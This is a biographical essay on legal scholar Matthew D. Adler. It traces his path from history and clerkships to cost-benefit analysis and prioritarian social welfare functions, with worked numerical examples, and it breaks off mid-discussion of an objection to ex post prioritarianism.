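# Matthew D. Adler: his career from law to welfare economics

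## Education, clerkships and academic posts

Matthew D. Adler (born 1962) is an American legal scholar who writes about how governments should decide whether to adopt a policy. At Duke University, he holds the Richard A. Horvitz chair in law and professorships in economics, philosophy and public policy, and he directs the Center for Law, Economics, and Public Policy. He first taught administrative and constitutional law, defended cost-benefit analysis with the law professor Eric Posner, and later argued that governments could use a better method. He is easy to confuse with Jonathan H. Adler, another law professor who comments on regulation and who, according to William & Mary Law School (2026), clerked on the same federal appeals court.

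Most of Matthew Adler's work falls within welfare economics, the branch of economics that studies which policies or allocations make people better off, and how to rank them. Cost-benefit analysis, the dominant method of evaluating policy in American government, adds up a policy's gains and losses to everyone, measured in money. Adler would use numbers for well-being instead of money. A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes by how well off each person is in them. Utilitarianism, one such rule, adds up everyone's well-being with equal weight. Prioritarianism, which Adler prefers, gives a gain in well-being more weight the worse off the recipient is.

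Utilitarianism and prioritarianism can look similar because both can favour the poor. In Duke Law School's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), Adler said, "A dollar isn't worth the same to everyone." A utilitarian would agree, since an extra hundred dollars usually does more for someone who has little money than for someone who has a lot. The two views differ when a policy could give exactly the same gain in well-being to either a person whose life is going badly or a person whose life is going well. A prioritarian would help the person who is badly off, while a utilitarian would have no preference.

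### From history to law

Adler trained first as a historian. He told Abrahamson and Jitendranath (2023), in *What Public Policy Can Be*, an interview for the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics*, that he went to Yale expecting to go on to medical school. Directed Studies, a first-year programme of great books in literature, philosophy and political thought, changed his mind. According to his January 2026 curriculum vitae (Duke Law School, 2026), he took his BA in history, summa cum laude, in 1984 and won a Marshall Scholarship, which funded two years at a British university for thirty students that year. He went to St Antony's College, Oxford, and earned an M.Litt. in modern history in 1987 with a thesis on British diplomacy and the politics of German unification from 1859 to 1865.

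He liked Oxford but decided against a doctorate in history, because his interests were more theoretical than the subject allowed. In 1986, when Wall Street was booming, he went to New York and spent two years as a management consultant at Oliver, Wyman & Co., then a small firm. He learned Excel there and still uses it. The simulation of risk regulation in his 2019 book *Measuring Social Welfare* runs on a spreadsheet.

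Adler went to law school hoping to become a law professor, and he thought a law degree would be useful even if he didn't. At Yale Law School (1988–91) he was a senior editor of the *Yale Law Journal* and a research assistant to Owen Fiss and Paul Gewirtz. Yale was a centre of law and economics, which analyses legal rules with economic tools. Adler had some exposure to the field there but took more classes in constitutional theory, and he dates his serious interest in economics to the years after he began teaching.

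### The clerkships and the way into cost-benefit analysis

After his JD in 1991, Adler worked as a law clerk, first to Harry Edwards, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit (1991–92), and then to Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the Supreme Court (1992–93). Such clerks are recent graduates whom judges hire as legal assistants, usually for a year. Adler told Abrahamson and Jitendranath that each Supreme Court justice had four clerks and perhaps a couple of assistants, and each appeals judge had three clerks. Before the court decided a case, the clerk read the briefs and the lower court's opinion and wrote the judge a memo of ten or fifteen pages on the issues, which the two then discussed. If the judge went on to write an opinion, the clerk prepared the first draft, and the judge's chambers circulated it to the other judges.

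Adler says that neither Edwards nor O'Connor ever told him which way a memo should come out. He found that in many cases, enough research showed one answer to be legally right or at least more persuasive, though he grants that the Supreme Court sometimes makes law without admitting it. When the interviewers asked whether the clerkships had shaped him, he said he hadn't really thought about it, then suggested that finding right answers through research had helped motivate his scholarship. This was a guess made thirty years later, but it fits his career-long search for the correct way to rank policies.

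The O'Connor Institute's *Matthew D. Adler* lists 33 opinions that O'Connor wrote during Adler's clerkship, 13 of them for the majority. The best known is *Shaw v. Reno* (June 1993), which allowed voters to challenge an oddly shaped voting district as a racial gerrymander. O'Connor had four clerks, and the list does not show which drafts were Adler's. In April 2024, when Duke awarded O'Connor its Bolch Prize for the Rule of Law, he joined two other former clerks for Duke University's *A Panel Discussion with Justice Sandra Day O’Connor’s Former Law Clerks* (2024).

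The year with Edwards mattered more for his later work. Clerks on the D.C. Circuit spend much of their year on administrative law, the law that governs agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, because a large share of the lawsuits against those agencies' rules and decisions go to that court. Adler thinks people leave either loving administrative law or hating it, and he left loving it, including the technical detail. He entered law teaching hoping to write a treatise on the subject, like the big doctrinal books of the 1950s, '60s and '70s, but he never did.

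Adler worked in 1994 as a litigation associate at Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison in New York. He had told the firm that he would probably leave for a university, and the firm didn't mind. In the autumn of 1993 and the winter of 1994 he gave a job talk at seven law schools, including Harvard, Yale and Chicago. The University of Pennsylvania Law School, where he had also given the talk, hired him, and he started there in 1995.

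Pennsylvania had him teach administrative law, food and drug law, and a course on theories of the administrative state. Cost-benefit analysis is hard to avoid in these subjects because, since the Reagan administration, presidents have ordered the major agencies to show that their regulations pass a cost-benefit test unless the statute calls for something else. For large regulations, the agency must also write a lengthy analysis, which the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, reviews. Looking back, Adler calls his path a winding one on which "every step made sense at the time." He told Abrahamson and Jitendranath that teaching administrative law got him interested in cost-benefit analysis, and that this interest led him to write about it with Posner, who had joined the Pennsylvania faculty a year before him.

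The dates support this account of Adler's career. His job talk of 1993–94 was titled "Agencies, Congress, and Constitutional Determinations", a public law subject with no obvious economics in it. The first talk on cost-benefit analysis listed in the CV that Duke Law School hosts was with Posner in the summer of 1997, after Adler had been teaching administrative law for more than two years.

### Learning the economics and the philosophy

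Adler has no doctorate in economics or philosophy, and his only graduate degree outside law is in diplomatic history. Yet much of his later published work is formal welfare economics or moral philosophy. When Abrahamson and Jitendranath asked whether he had always had the training or had picked it up on the job, he said it was some of each.

Alongside his undergraduate history courses at Yale, Adler took multivariable calculus, real analysis (the rigorous theory behind calculus), mathematical economics and game theory. Directed Studies had already introduced him to philosophy. This was far short of research training, but it let him read the literature. He now tells students to take as much mathematics and philosophy as they can for the same reason, since they can decide later what to work on.

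Adler learned philosophy mostly by arguing with colleagues at Pennsylvania, which had a strong group in legal philosophy, including Michael Moore, Heidi Hurd and Stephen Perry. He remembers them as leading defenders of deontology, the view that some acts, such as killing one person to save five, can be wrong even when they bring about a better result. He learned from them how deep a serious argument has to go, but he remained persuaded by welfare-consequentialism, the view that choices should be judged by their outcomes and outcomes by people's well-being. He told his interviewers that he is not a hundred percent confident in it.

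Adler also had a reason for not trying to settle the dispute between consequentialism and deontology. Jules Coleman, who had taught him legal theory at Yale, once told him that scholars can answer the penultimate questions but not the ultimate ones. Adler thought another book on the dispute would persuade nobody, whereas the details of welfare-consequentialism were badly underdeveloped, both in theory and in application. He compares his decision to a consultant's advice to a company about where the market has room. Critics who reject welfare-consequentialism will reasonably find this unsatisfying, since much of his work assumes what they dispute.

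Adler relied on collaborators for economics. Chris Sanchirico, a Pennsylvania law professor with a PhD in economics, taught him a great deal around the time Adler was moving on from cost-benefit analysis. Marc Fleurbaey, an economist with strong philosophical interests, came to a conference at Pennsylvania in 2008 or 2009 and became a regular co-author. Posner taught him a different lesson by always wanting to know the bottom line. Adler reckons that their 2006 book would have been three times as long and much less influential if he had written it alone.

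His advice to anyone who finds a topic too hard is to look for a co-author, but he warns that the partnership has to work for its own sake and that everyone has to do a full share. He seems to have relied on co-authors a good deal himself, since his articles in the more mathematical journals, such as *Theoretical Economics* and the *Journal of Health Economics*, were all written with economists. His solo articles in academic journals outside law are often in *Economics and Philosophy*, where argument matters more than proofs. Asked to name his field, he chose "Law, Economics, and Philosophy" and rejected "philosophy of economics" because it would put economics first.

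### Pennsylvania, the visiting posts and Duke

Adler stayed at Pennsylvania until 2012. He was an assistant professor for five years, became a full professor in 2000 and took the Leon Meltzer chair in 2006. At the time, Penn Almanac's *New Endowed Chair at the Law School* described him as a writer on constitutional law, administrative law and regulation who drew on moral philosophy and welfare economics. Duke Law School's *Matthew Adler* now describes his research as centred on prioritarianism, which he applies to climate change, risk regulation and health policy.

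Adler's visiting posts also moved away from law. Up to 2011 they were all in law faculties: Virginia (autumn 2002), Chicago (spring 2003), Columbia (spring 2009), Bar-Ilan in Israel (December 2010) and Duke itself (autumn 2011). Since then they have all been elsewhere. He visited the Fondation Maison des Sciences de l'Homme in Paris in June 2012, the Max Planck Institute of Economics in Jena in July 2013, and the Institute of Social Science at the University of Tokyo in July 2023. His longest visiting connection was with the Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science at the London School of Economics, where he was a visitor in June 2015 and June 2016 and then Ludwig M. Lachmann Professorial Research Fellow from 2017 to 2020. LSE's *Prof Matthew Adler to take up Lachmann Fellowship* (2017) announced a two-year post, with a quarter of each academic year in London and seminars for doctoral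 students, but the fellowship lasted three years.

He moved to Duke in 2012. Duke University's *Matthew D. Adler* lists appointments in law and economics from 2012 to the present, and in public policy, in the Sanford School, from 2013 to the present. It lists his philosophy appointment from 2012 to 2017 and again from 2021, although his CV lists his full title, which covers all four subjects, continuously from 2012. In February 2026 Duke Law School described him as holding the same chair and still directing the centre.

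Adler is the centre's founding director and has used it mainly to hold conferences. Their subjects closely follow his interests: happiness research in 2013, inequality and the economics of climate change in 2015, equality of opportunity in 2016, population ethics in 2017, and animals and social welfare in 2019, with a second conference on animals in 2024. The conferences also help him finish edited books. He told Abrahamson and Jitendranath that contributors can put off a draft indefinitely by email, but nobody likes to arrive at a conference with nothing to present.

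Adler's teaching has changed much less than his research. He has taught administrative law in nearly every academic year since the spring of 1995, including 2025–26. Duke Law School's *200.01 Administrative Law* describes a conventional course on how agencies make rules and decide cases, how far the president and Congress control them, and how courts review what they do. He has taught constitutional law for almost as long. He tells people who think legal doctrine must be dull to teach that he enjoys the analysis, working out with a class how a court should decide a case from the materials it has.

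Adler teaches his research mainly in a seminar that he has given at Duke, on and off, since 2013–14. Duke Law School's *718.01 Social Choice Theory* describes the autumn 2019 version. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences, or other measures of individual well-being, into a collective ranking. Its most famous result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. The seminar then covers social welfare functions, which economists use to study taxation and climate change, and cost-benefit analysis. Law students need no advanced mathematics, but Adler warns them not to be "math phobic". More recently he has taught Law and Morality, a course he first taught at Pennsylvania twenty years earlier.

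Most of his prizes have been for teaching, and he won them at Pennsylvania. He received the law school's Harvey Levin award in 2001 and again in 2006, by student vote. In 2007 he won the Lindback Award, one of eight given across the university, and in 2010 the A. Leo Levin Award for an introductory course. Duke Law School gave him its faculty award for scholarly research in 2023.

Adler co-edited *Legal Theory* from 2008 to 2017 and *Economics and Philosophy* from 2017 to 2022, and he remains on the editorial boards of both. His Duke Law School faculty page still lists the *Economics and Philosophy* editorship and the London fellowship as current, but both have ended according to the dates in his CV.

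## Legal scholarship at Pennsylvania and the defence of cost-benefit analysis

In his first ten years at Pennsylvania, Adler published about as much on constitutional law as on regulation. In both fields, he generally took an idea that lawyers use freely, such as the violation of a right or the message a law sends, worked out what it could mean, and asked whether it gave anyone a moral reason to act.

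### What a constitutional right protects against

In *Rights Against Rules*, Adler (1998) argued that a constitutional right protects a person only against certain rules, rather than protecting actions such as speaking or worshipping. His main example is *Texas v. Johnson*, the Supreme Court's flag-burning case. Johnson burned an American flag at a political demonstration, and Texas convicted him under a statute against desecrating flags, sentencing him to a year in prison and a $2,000 fine. The Court overturned the conviction because Texas could not justify a law directed at what flag-burning communicates. The justices stressed that Texas hadn't prosecuted him for trespass, disorderly conduct or arson. If he had burned a government-owned flag, Texas could have punished the same act as destruction of government property, and he would have had no constitutional complaint.

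Adler considers two ways to explain why Johnson should win. On the Direct Account, Texas wrongs Johnson by punishing him for his speech, even if he also destroyed property or injured a bystander. On the Derivative Account, which Adler defends, the statute is flawed because it covers some people who burn flags without harming anyone. Texas should not punish these people, so it must repeal or narrow the rule. Johnson may or may not be one of them, but his case gives a court the occasion to strike down the rule.

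This qualifies the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's famous position that phrases such as "equal protection" refer to moral principles and make them part of the Constitution. Adler agrees that they do. But on his account, when a court finds that a rule violates someone's constitutional rights, this finding gives a moral reason to change the rule, but it doesn't mean that the government morally wronged that person.

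Many readers will find this hard to accept, since people who go to court over their rights usually think that they themselves were wronged. Linda Ross Meyer, a law professor at Quinnipiac, took Adler to mean that many constitutional rights are pragmatic instruments for correcting rules, not personal moral rights. Heidi Hurd, one of the deontologists on the Pennsylvania faculty, called the article "impressive and important" in *Moral Rights and Legal Rules*, which set out her own natural law theory.

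Richard Fallon of Harvard Law School objected to the mechanics of Adler's model. He proposed that a court should look within an invalid rule for a valid, separable part that covers the person before it, and excuse that person only if there is none. Suppose a city bans all protests in a park, and a protester has blocked the ambulance entrance. On Fallon's model, a court might read the ban as containing a valid ban on blocking the entrance, and uphold the penalty. In *Rights, Rules and the Structure of Constitutional Adjudication*, Adler (2000) answered that Fallon's model is better than Adler's only if it does more to implement constitutional norms, which Fallon had not tried to show.

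### Whether a law can be wrong because of what it says

In *Expressive theories of law* (2000), Adler discussed scholars who judge laws partly by their meaning. Richard Pildes had used such a theory to defend *Shaw v. Reno*, the voting-district decision that O'Connor wrote during Adler's year as her clerk. Pildes thought that a bizarrely shaped district could do harm through the "social messages" it conveyed about race, even if it diluted nobody's vote. Dan Kahan argued that a fine seems to mean that people may commit the crime if they pay for it, so a state that wants a cheaper punishment than prison should shame offenders instead. Cass Sunstein had suggested that a society might pass a law against discrimination for expressive reasons without knowing whether it helped anyone, though he later moved away from the idea that expression matters regardless of its consequences.

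Adler accepted that what officials say can have effects. A utilitarian would agree that an official should make a speech if it would leave people better off. He disputed the further claim that the linguistic meaning of an official act in itself affects whether the act is right. He went through the plausible moral considerations, such as welfare and desert, looking for any that apply only to acts with a linguistic meaning. Apart from a possible duty not to lie, he found almost none, and he concluded that expressive theories are not persuasive.

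In *Expressive Theories of Law*, published in the same issue of the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, Pildes and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replied that Adler had confused expression with communication. A person communicates an attitude by trying to get others to recognise it, but can express one without meaning to. A shoplifter's furtive glances, for example, express an intention to steal that the shoplifter wants to hide. Similarly, legislators who take the vote away from black citizens express contempt for them, even if the legislators feel none and are only pandering to white voters. Words alone are not always enough to express an attitude. If a judge told a violent criminal that the state condemned the crime, but then let the criminal go, the public would conclude that the judge didn't mean it.

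Their deeper objection was to Adler's search for an expressive consideration in a list of moral considerations, which they compared to looking for multiplication in a list of the kinds of number. In their view, expressive principles govern how other considerations may count as reasons. For example, it is fine to skip television to spare yourself some unpleasantness, but callous to skip visiting your mother in hospital for the same reason. They also argued that Adler's earlier article supported their view. They agreed with him that constitutional rights are rights against rules, and thought the best explanation was that such rights stop the state from acting for certain purposes, which is an expressive idea.

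Adler conceded almost all of Anderson and Pildes's points but denied that they had refuted him. In *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, he distinguished four senses of "expressive" and pointed out that his article had dealt only with linguistic meaning. Anderson and Pildes were defending a theory about attitudes, which he had neither endorsed nor attacked, so the two sides had "failed to join issue".

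I think that is right, but it leaves Adler with a smaller result than his first article seemed to promise. Pildes had written about messages, and Kahan about what punishments say, so Adler had some reason to read them as he did. Still, the exchange did not weaken the version of the theory that Pildes was prepared to defend. This matters for cost-benefit analysis because critics often say that putting a price on a wilderness expresses the wrong attitude towards it. Adler's argument answers that complaint only if the critic objects to the price as a statement.

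### The rule of recognition

Adler's other main subject in legal theory was what makes something law. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that every legal system rests on a rule of recognition, a shared practice among officials that settles what counts as law. On Hart's view, the United States Constitution is law because officials treat it as law; its own declaration that it is law is not enough to make it so.

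Duke Law School lists two articles by Adler on the subject from 2006. One, subtitled "Whose Practices Ground U.S. Law?", connects Hart's theory with popular constitutionalism, the view that ordinary citizens, and not only courts, should have authority over what the Constitution means. If the practice of citizens grounds the law, judges can all be wrong about its most basic rule, which is hardly possible if the judges' own practice grounds it.

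American law is also difficult for Hart's theory to explain because judges disagree about how to read the Constitution. Some look to what its framers believed, and others give those beliefs little weight. If the rule of recognition is a shared practice, it is unclear how either group could be legally correct about a method that the other rejects. Adler and the legal philosopher Kenneth Himma edited a volume on Hart's theory and American law, *The Rule of Recognition and the U.S. Constitution* (2009), and Adler contributed a chapter on social facts and constitutional interpretation. He returned to disputes over interpretation in a 2012 article based on a lecture at William & Mary.

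### Eric Posner and the trouble with Kaldor-Hicks

By the time of the 2009 volume, Adler had been writing about cost-benefit analysis (CBA) with Eric Posner, who moved from Pennsylvania to the University of Chicago, for a decade. Adler told Abrahamson and Jitendranath that Posner kept asking what the two of them were recommending, and whether they could say it clearly "without losing the forest for the trees".

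Their first article, *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1999), began from the puzzle that American agencies were using CBA more than ever while its reputation among American academics was at its lowest. Congress had first ordered agencies to weigh costs and benefits in 1936, for flood-control projects. The method was popular in the 1960s but fell out of favour in the 1970s, when analysts struggled to find believable values for human life and the environment, and its technical, utilitarian character did not suit the politics of the time. Executive orders from the Reagan and Clinton administrations then made it routine for regulations, and Congress required it in numerous statutes. In the fifteen years to the late 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency alone spent tens of millions of dollars on such analyses.

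As part of their case for cost-benefit analysis, Adler and Posner argued that presidents have a practical reason to insist on it. Presidents can promote or fire officials and raise or cut budgets, but they can use these powers sensibly only if they can tell whether an agency's projects are any good. Numbers, and a simple procedure for combining them, are easier to check than an agency's general assurance that a rule is wise. Adler and Posner's 2006 book, *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, has a chapter on political oversight.

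Economists usually defended CBA differently. They had long agreed that a change is good if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, a condition known as Pareto superiority. Almost no government project meets it, because nearly every project hurts somebody. In the 1930s, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, now called Kaldor-Hicks efficiency. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Suppose that a project gives $1,000 to someone with an income of $200,000 and costs $600 to someone with an income of $20,000. The winner could pay the loser $600 and still be $400 ahead, so the project passes. The test was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid interpersonal comparisons, which are judgments that one person is better off or gains more than another. In American law schools, people often defend it by saying that the government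 should make the pie bigger.

Adler's main objection is that compensation that nobody pays cannot justify a project. He put it as a dilemma in a later essay for The Regulatory Review. If the winner pays the $600, the project harms nobody, and we can approve it for that reason without CBA. If the winner doesn't pay, the poorer person is $600 worse off, and it is hard to see why a payment that was only possible should make that acceptable.

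In 1941, the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can contradict itself, ranking each of two options above the other. For example, under policy X, Ann has two loaves and Ben has one cheese. Under policy Y, Ann has one loaf and Ben has two cheeses. Each would rather have a loaf and a cheese than two of either.

- **Moving from Y to X:** Ann gains a loaf and Ben loses a cheese. Ann could give Ben the extra loaf, which would leave him with a loaf and a cheese. He likes that better than two cheeses, and she is no worse off than under Y. So X beats Y.
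- **Moving from X to Y:** Ben gains a cheese and Ann loses a loaf. Ben could give Ann the extra cheese, which would leave her with a loaf and a cheese. She likes that better than two loaves, and he is no worse off than under X. So Y beats X.

The Kaldor-Hicks test can favour each of two policies over the other, and when it does, a government can't use it to choose between them. Theoretical economists knew this within a few years of Kaldor and Hicks's proposal, but applied economists and government agencies went on treating the test as the standard, which Adler finds strange.

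### Cost-benefit analysis as a rough proxy

Adler and Posner kept cost-benefit analysis but replaced its theoretical basis. They first rejected the doubt that had made Kaldor-Hicks attractive, which was about whether one person's gains and losses can be compared with another's. People make such comparisons all the time, and nobody seriously doubts that losing a leg in an accident harms one person more than missing a bus harms another. Once an economist allows these comparisons, it makes sense to ask whether a project raises people's overall well-being, even when some of them lose.

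Adler and Posner then argued that overall well-being matters morally, though other things may matter too. They meant their defence to appeal to anyone who thinks a government should care how well its citizens' lives go. That includes people who also believe in rights or a fairer distribution, and people who think well-being consists of pleasure, or of things that are good for us whether we want them or not. This commitment is much weaker than utilitarianism, which makes the argument harder to dismiss, but it also means that a good result in a cost-benefit analysis is never enough by itself to settle whether a project is right.

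The most important step was to treat CBA as a decision procedure rather than a moral standard. A moral standard defines what makes a project good, while a decision procedure is a method officials use to find good projects. Every such method leads to some mistakes and takes resources to use. Adler and Posner thought that agencies should use the one that minimises the harm from its mistakes and the expense of using it, taken together. An agency that tried to compare everyone's well-being directly might make fewer mistakes in principle, but it would need far more information, and its officials would have more room to reach the answer they wanted. A critic of CBA therefore has to show that another method would do better overall, not just that CBA sometimes approves a bad project.

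The project with the two incomes shows the kind of mistake they had in mind. An analyst using CBA adds $1,000 and subtracts $600, for a gain of $400. But an extra dollar usually does more for a poorer person, and a common way to represent this is to let well-being equal the natural logarithm of income:

| | Income before | Income after | Change in money | Change in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
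| Richer person | $200,000 | $201,000 | +$1,000 | +0.005 |
| Poorer person | $20,000 | $19,400 | −$600 | −0.030 |
| Total | | | +$400 | −0.025 |

The project passes the cost-benefit test but lowers overall well-being. On these assumptions, it would raise well-being only if it cost the poorer person less than about $100. If both people had started with $100,000, the same gain and loss would have produced a net gain in both money and well-being. CBA therefore works best as a proxy for well-being when winners and losers have similar incomes. Adler and Posner said that when winners and losers have very unequal wealth, agencies may need to abandon CBA or modify it, for example by multiplying each person's gains and losses by the value of an extra dollar to that person.

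Money is also a misleading measure when people's preferences are a poor guide to their own good. Analysts usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it and a cost by what they would accept to put up with it. Someone who doesn't know that a chemical causes cancer will pay nothing to keep it out of the water, yet will be much better off without it. People also care about things that don't affect their own lives, such as the recovery of a stranger they will never meet, and satisfying those wishes may not make them better off. Adler and Posner wanted agencies to correct for both problems. They wrote a separate article about this in 2000 and included it in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a collection they edited with contributions from Amartya Sen, Martha Nussbaum, Gary Becker and others.

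These corrections make CBA more accurate, but they also weaken the case for using it. An official who decides which preferences to correct, and how much a dollar is worth to different people, has more discretion than one who only adds up prices. The result is also harder for a president to check. Adler and Posner recognised this and declined to give a general formula, because the right adjustments depend on how competent an agency is and how closely politicians can watch it. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much of agencies' actual use of CBA their argument supports.

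### The exchange with three sceptics

The fullest criticism, published in *Regulation & Governance*, came from three law professors who were sceptical of CBA. In *Cost–benefit analysis*, Sinden, Kysar and Driesen (2009) called the 2006 book the most ambitious and credible attempt so far to give the method a theoretical foundation, and praised its humility and open-mindedness. But they asked why analysts who may remove bad preferences from the calculation may not also add good ones that people lack. They also doubted that well-being would keep the limited role that Adler and Posner gave it, because in practice an official with a single figure for net benefits may stop thinking about rights and distribution, which have no figure.

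Their best objection started from the book's own argument that CBA is only an imperfect proxy for well-being. If so, whether it is accurate enough to be useful depends on how it performs in practice, which theory alone cannot establish, and another imperfect procedure might do better.

In *New foundations of cost–benefit analysis*, Adler and Posner (2009) replied that the criticisms either misunderstood their approach or demanded more than any reasonable procedure could deliver. To show this, they argued that the critics' preferred method, feasibility analysis, had little to recommend it. Under that method, a regulator makes an industry reduce a danger as far as it technically and economically can. The following year, Posner and Jonathan Masur argued that feasibility analysis has no normative justification and leads to both too much regulation and too little. Driesen then defended it in the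 *Harvard Environmental Law Review*.

Adler and Posner were entitled to ask for an alternative, since they had claimed only that CBA was better than its rivals. But the weakness of one rival doesn't show that CBA tracks well-being closely enough to rely on. Their 1999 claim that the alternatives would typically cost more was a prediction about how agencies behave, and the critics were right that it needed evidence. Adler soon came to think that governments could do better than CBA as a rough proxy for well-being, but he wanted to replace it with a more direct measure, not with feasibility analysis.

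## The turn to social welfare functions and priority for the worse off

If cost-benefit analysis (CBA) is only a rough proxy for well-being, a government might do better to measure well-being itself. Adler told Abrahamson and Jitendranath that this was why he moved on from CBA after 2006: "But why have a rough proxy? Can we not do better?" A proxy for total well-being also ignores how well-being is distributed. *Beyond Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012), published in The Regulatory Review, explains that standard CBA treats a costless transfer of income from rich people to poor people as neutral, because the dollars lost equal the dollars gained. Adler wanted a method that could count such a transfer as an improvement.

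Adler also wrote with Chris Sanchirico, the Pennsylvania colleague who taught him much of his economics. In *Inequality and Uncertainty*, published the same year as Adler's book with Posner, Adler and Sanchirico (2006) asked what fairness requires when nobody knows how a policy will turn out. Adler then set out his full theory in the 635-page *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019) is a shorter and more accessible account for students and for law professors with little background in economics or philosophy.

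The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson introduced social welfare functions (SWFs) around 1940. In 1970 Amartya Sen developed the version that Adler builds on, and in 1971 James Mirrlees used SWFs to work out how steeply a government should tax income, which later won him a Nobel Prize. Adler and Norheim write in *Prioritarianism in Practice* that economists have studied SWFs that favour the worse off since the 1970s, though not under the name "prioritarian". Adler credits Sen and Mirrlees. His own contribution was to argue that governments could use SWFs for policy of every kind, and to work out the moral philosophy behind them. Duke Law School says in a February 2026 news story that he "pioneered" the SWF method in the 2019 book, but he had already defended it at length in 2012.

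### Measuring well-being

The method has three parts, and the first is a measure of well-being. An analyst describes each possible outcome of a policy and gives every person in that outcome a number. If Sally's number is higher than Lou's, Sally is better off.

Many economists doubt that anyone can compare two people in this way. Adler had already rejected that doubt in his work with Posner, and in *Measuring Social Welfare* he adds a mathematical argument. If comparisons make sense only within one person's life, then multiplying all of one person's well-being numbers by ten changes nothing real, so it shouldn't change the ranking of outcomes. But any rule that meets this condition, and also favours every policy that helps someone and hurts nobody, must be a kind of dictatorship. One person's well-being settles every choice that affects that person, a second person's well-being settles the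 choices that are left, and so on.

Abrahamson and Jitendranath suggested this was backwards, since a theory of well-being should be true independently of what an SWF needs. Adler replied that we adjust our views about well-being and about ethics until they fit together. This is reasonable, but it won't persuade an economist who is more confident that comparisons are meaningless than that governments need an SWF.

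To get the numbers, Adler adapted an idea from the economist John Harsanyi. People's ordinary preferences rank things that might happen to them, while their extended preferences rank whole lives, including other people's. For example, someone might rather be a healthy teacher on a modest salary than a rich lawyer in constant pain. If people also rank gambles between lives, an analyst can work out how much better one life is than another. In practice, the analyst would have to infer most of these preferences from ordinary data, such as the financial risks people take and their answers to health surveys.

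People will disagree about which lives are better. In *Well-Being and Equity*, a draft introduction to his 2012 book, Adler proposed keeping a set of scales that reflects everyone's extended preferences, and calling one life better than another only if all the scales agree. This leaves some lives unranked, so he uses a single scale for practical work.

As in his work with Posner, Adler corrects for preferences that rest on poor information. His example in the 2019 book is Felix, who wants to be a litigator because he has watched courtroom dramas. Adler, a former litigation associate, said "Maybe a little bit" when the interviewers asked whether Felix was autobiographical.

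### Ranking the lists of numbers

Each outcome is now a list of numbers, w₁ to wₙ, and the second part of the method is a rule for ranking the lists. The utilitarian rule adds them up:

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The prioritarian rule puts each number through a function g before adding:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function g is increasing, so a gain for anyone always raises the total. It is also strictly concave, which means that its curve gets flatter as w rises, so an extra unit of well-being adds less to the total the better off the recipient is. The square root is a simple example. Suppose that a government can raise one person from 10 to 13 or another from 40 to 45:

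| | Gain in w | Gain in √w |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 13 | 3 | 0.44 |
| From 40 to 45 | 5 | 0.38 |

The utilitarian helps the person at 40, who gains more. A prioritarian who uses the square root helps the person at 10.

Adler's main reason for preferring the prioritarian rule is the Pigou-Dalton principle. Suppose one person is at 10 and another at 2, and a policy moves 3 units of well-being from the first to the second, leaving them at 7 and 5. This is an improvement under Pigou-Dalton, but a utilitarian sees no difference, since the total is 12 either way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), Adler and Nils Holtug, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, defend the principle by thinking of each person as having a claim to the outcome that is better for them. Both people here have 3 units at stake. If people's level of well-being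 affects the strength of their claims at all, the person at 2 must have the stronger claim.

Egalitarians also accept this transfer, but unlike prioritarians, they think inequality is bad in itself. Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose 1991 lecture made prioritarianism famous, compared the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. A prioritarian can therefore ignore everyone whom a policy doesn't affect. If inequality itself matters, however, the right policy today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

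The prioritarian rule requires more information than the utilitarian one, though. Someone has to decide how sharply g bends. If g(w) is w to the power of 0.9, which is almost a straight line, the prioritarian in the example agrees with the utilitarian. The zero point matters too. If everyone's number goes up by 100, the choice is between raising one person from 110 to 113 and another from 140 to 145. The gains are still 3 and 5, but the better-off person's gain now counts for more under the square root, 0.21 against 0.14. Adler accepts that his preferred family of functions, which includes the square root, needs a meaningful zero, low enough that nobody's life falls below it. A utilitarian choosing between policies for a fixed population can put the zero anywhere.

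### Choosing when the outcome is uncertain

Governments rarely know what a policy will do, so the third part of the method is a rule for uncertainty. Suppose a policy has an equal chance of leaving Carlie at 80 and Dave at 20, or the other way round. The alternative leaves both at 49 for certain. Each expects 50 on average from the gamble, so it is the better prospect for both. But however it turns out, one person will be at 80 and the other at 20, and a prioritarian who adds up the square roots thinks this is worse than having both at 49 (13.4 against 14).

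An "ex ante" rule applies g to each person's expected well-being and favours the gamble. An "ex post" rule applies g to the well-being people actually end up with, averages over the possible outcomes, and favours the sure thing. Adler and Sanchirico concluded that anyone who judges policies only by people's well-being must use an ex post rule. They admitted that this was counterintuitive, because every ex post rule that gives weight to equality will sometimes reject a policy that gives everyone better prospects. Adler kept to this conclusion in the 2012 book. The ex ante rule also has a serious problem, because in this example it picks a policy that is certain to turn out worse by the prioritarian's own standard.

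Utilitarians don't face this choice. The gamble gives a total of 100 whatever happens, and the alternative gives 98, so the gamble is better both before and after the outcome is known. Utilitarians avoid the conflict only because they don't care how the total is divided, but avoiding it is still an advantage of their view.

### Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection

The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued that the ex post rule goes wrong even when a choice affects only one person. Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances, and she needs treatment before anyone knows which. Her well-being would be:

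| | If severe | If slight | Average | Average of √w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| Treatment for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.29 |

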